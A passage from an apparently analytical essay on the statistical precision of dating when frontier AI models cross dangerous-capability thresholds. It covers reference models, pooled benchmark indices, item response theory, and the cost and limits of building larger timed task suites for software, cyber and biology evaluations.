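The design assumes that someone knows how dangerous the reference model is. That may be easier to establish for one model than for every release. A developer could, for instance, test one model in a large human trial and then compare its successors with it on automated tests. Any error in judging the reference model's danger would shift every later crossing date in the same direction. The developer would also have to keep the reference model available, because its old scores can't be reliably compared with new ones once the test setup changes.

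### Pooled indices

Combining many tests increases the number of items with little extra effort. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses item response theory to place models on one scale across many benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index's values are harder to interpret than a time horizon because they have no connection to an outside quantity such as hours of human work.

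When an analyst pools tests, the weights affect how reliable the result is. Wang warns that a plain average of MMLU, which has more than 10,000 questions, and HumanEval, which has 164, is probably less reliable than MMLU alone. To compare two models, Wang recommends dividing the difference in their scores on each test by its standard error before combining the results. *Signal and Noise* reports that leaving out noisy benchmarks also makes evaluations more reliable.

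Pooling tests reduces item-sampling and run-to-run error, and part of the setup error if the tests use different setups. Ten unrelated 50-item tests would cut the spread on the invented test from 4.8 months to 1.5. This assumes that all ten measure the ability in the threshold. A threshold for virology or hacking concerns one ability, which may run ahead of the general trend or lag behind it. If that lead or lag has a standard deviation of more than 1.2 months, the pooled index gives a less precise crossing date than the single 50-item test.

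A gap of that size seems likely for at least some dangerous abilities. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* needed three scales to describe models' results on eight safety benchmarks, and She and Lin got their best results by allowing for several abilities within one agent's test. A pooled index is better for estimating the general pace of progress, and an analyst can combine that estimate with a specialized test of the level.

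### Is the floor a matter of money?

The costs above suggest that developers could afford much lower floors, since the sums are small for companies that train frontier models. Timing 1,000 eight-hour tasks at $1,600 each would cost $1.6 million. With five runs per item under five different setups, those tasks would reduce the spread on the invented test to 1.2 months. Timing fifty 160-hour tasks once each would cost about $400,000.

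Replacing items that have become too easy is affordable too. On the invented test, the Rasch model implies that the frontier's success rate on a typical item rises from 15% to 85% in 7.6 months. Outside that range, a run yields less than half the maximum information. Maintaining 200 useful items would require about 315 new ones a year, which would take roughly 10,000 hours of timed work and cost roughly $500,000.

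But money cannot speed up every step. A 160-hour attempt takes about a month of full-time work, and Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers to do it, since they might have to leave their jobs. Recent models already have horizons of around 40 hours, so 160-hour tasks are only two doublings ahead and, at 3.6 months per doubling, would extend the suite's range by about seven months. Estimating task lengths instead, as METR did for its very long tasks in November, avoids that work but introduces errors that more runs cannot remove.

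Dangerous-capability tests are harder to enlarge because few people are qualified to write the items, which often have to stay secret. The shortage of writers is probably less serious for cybersecurity, where a computer can often check whether an attack worked and systems such as the one in *SecProbe* can generate tasks automatically. No comparable shortcut exists for biology items whose answers depend on laboratory work.

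Ndzomga notes that adding items also does not correct faulty graders or an unrepresentative choice of tasks. Buying items from whoever can supply them may change the kind of tasks the test represents.

When models outgrow a test suite, it matters less for dating past crossings, because evaluators can still write new items and run them on old models that the developer has kept. A developer deciding this month whether to add safeguards has to use the items that already exist.

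The argument that more spending can reduce the noise is therefore strong for software tasks and past crossings, but much weaker for current decisions about weapons. On the invented test, with unlimited runs under four setups, the spread in the estimated crossing date is still 7.0 months with 12 hard items and 3.5 months with 50. Developers can afford these runs and setups today, but reducing the spread further requires having more suitable items ready before the models arrive.
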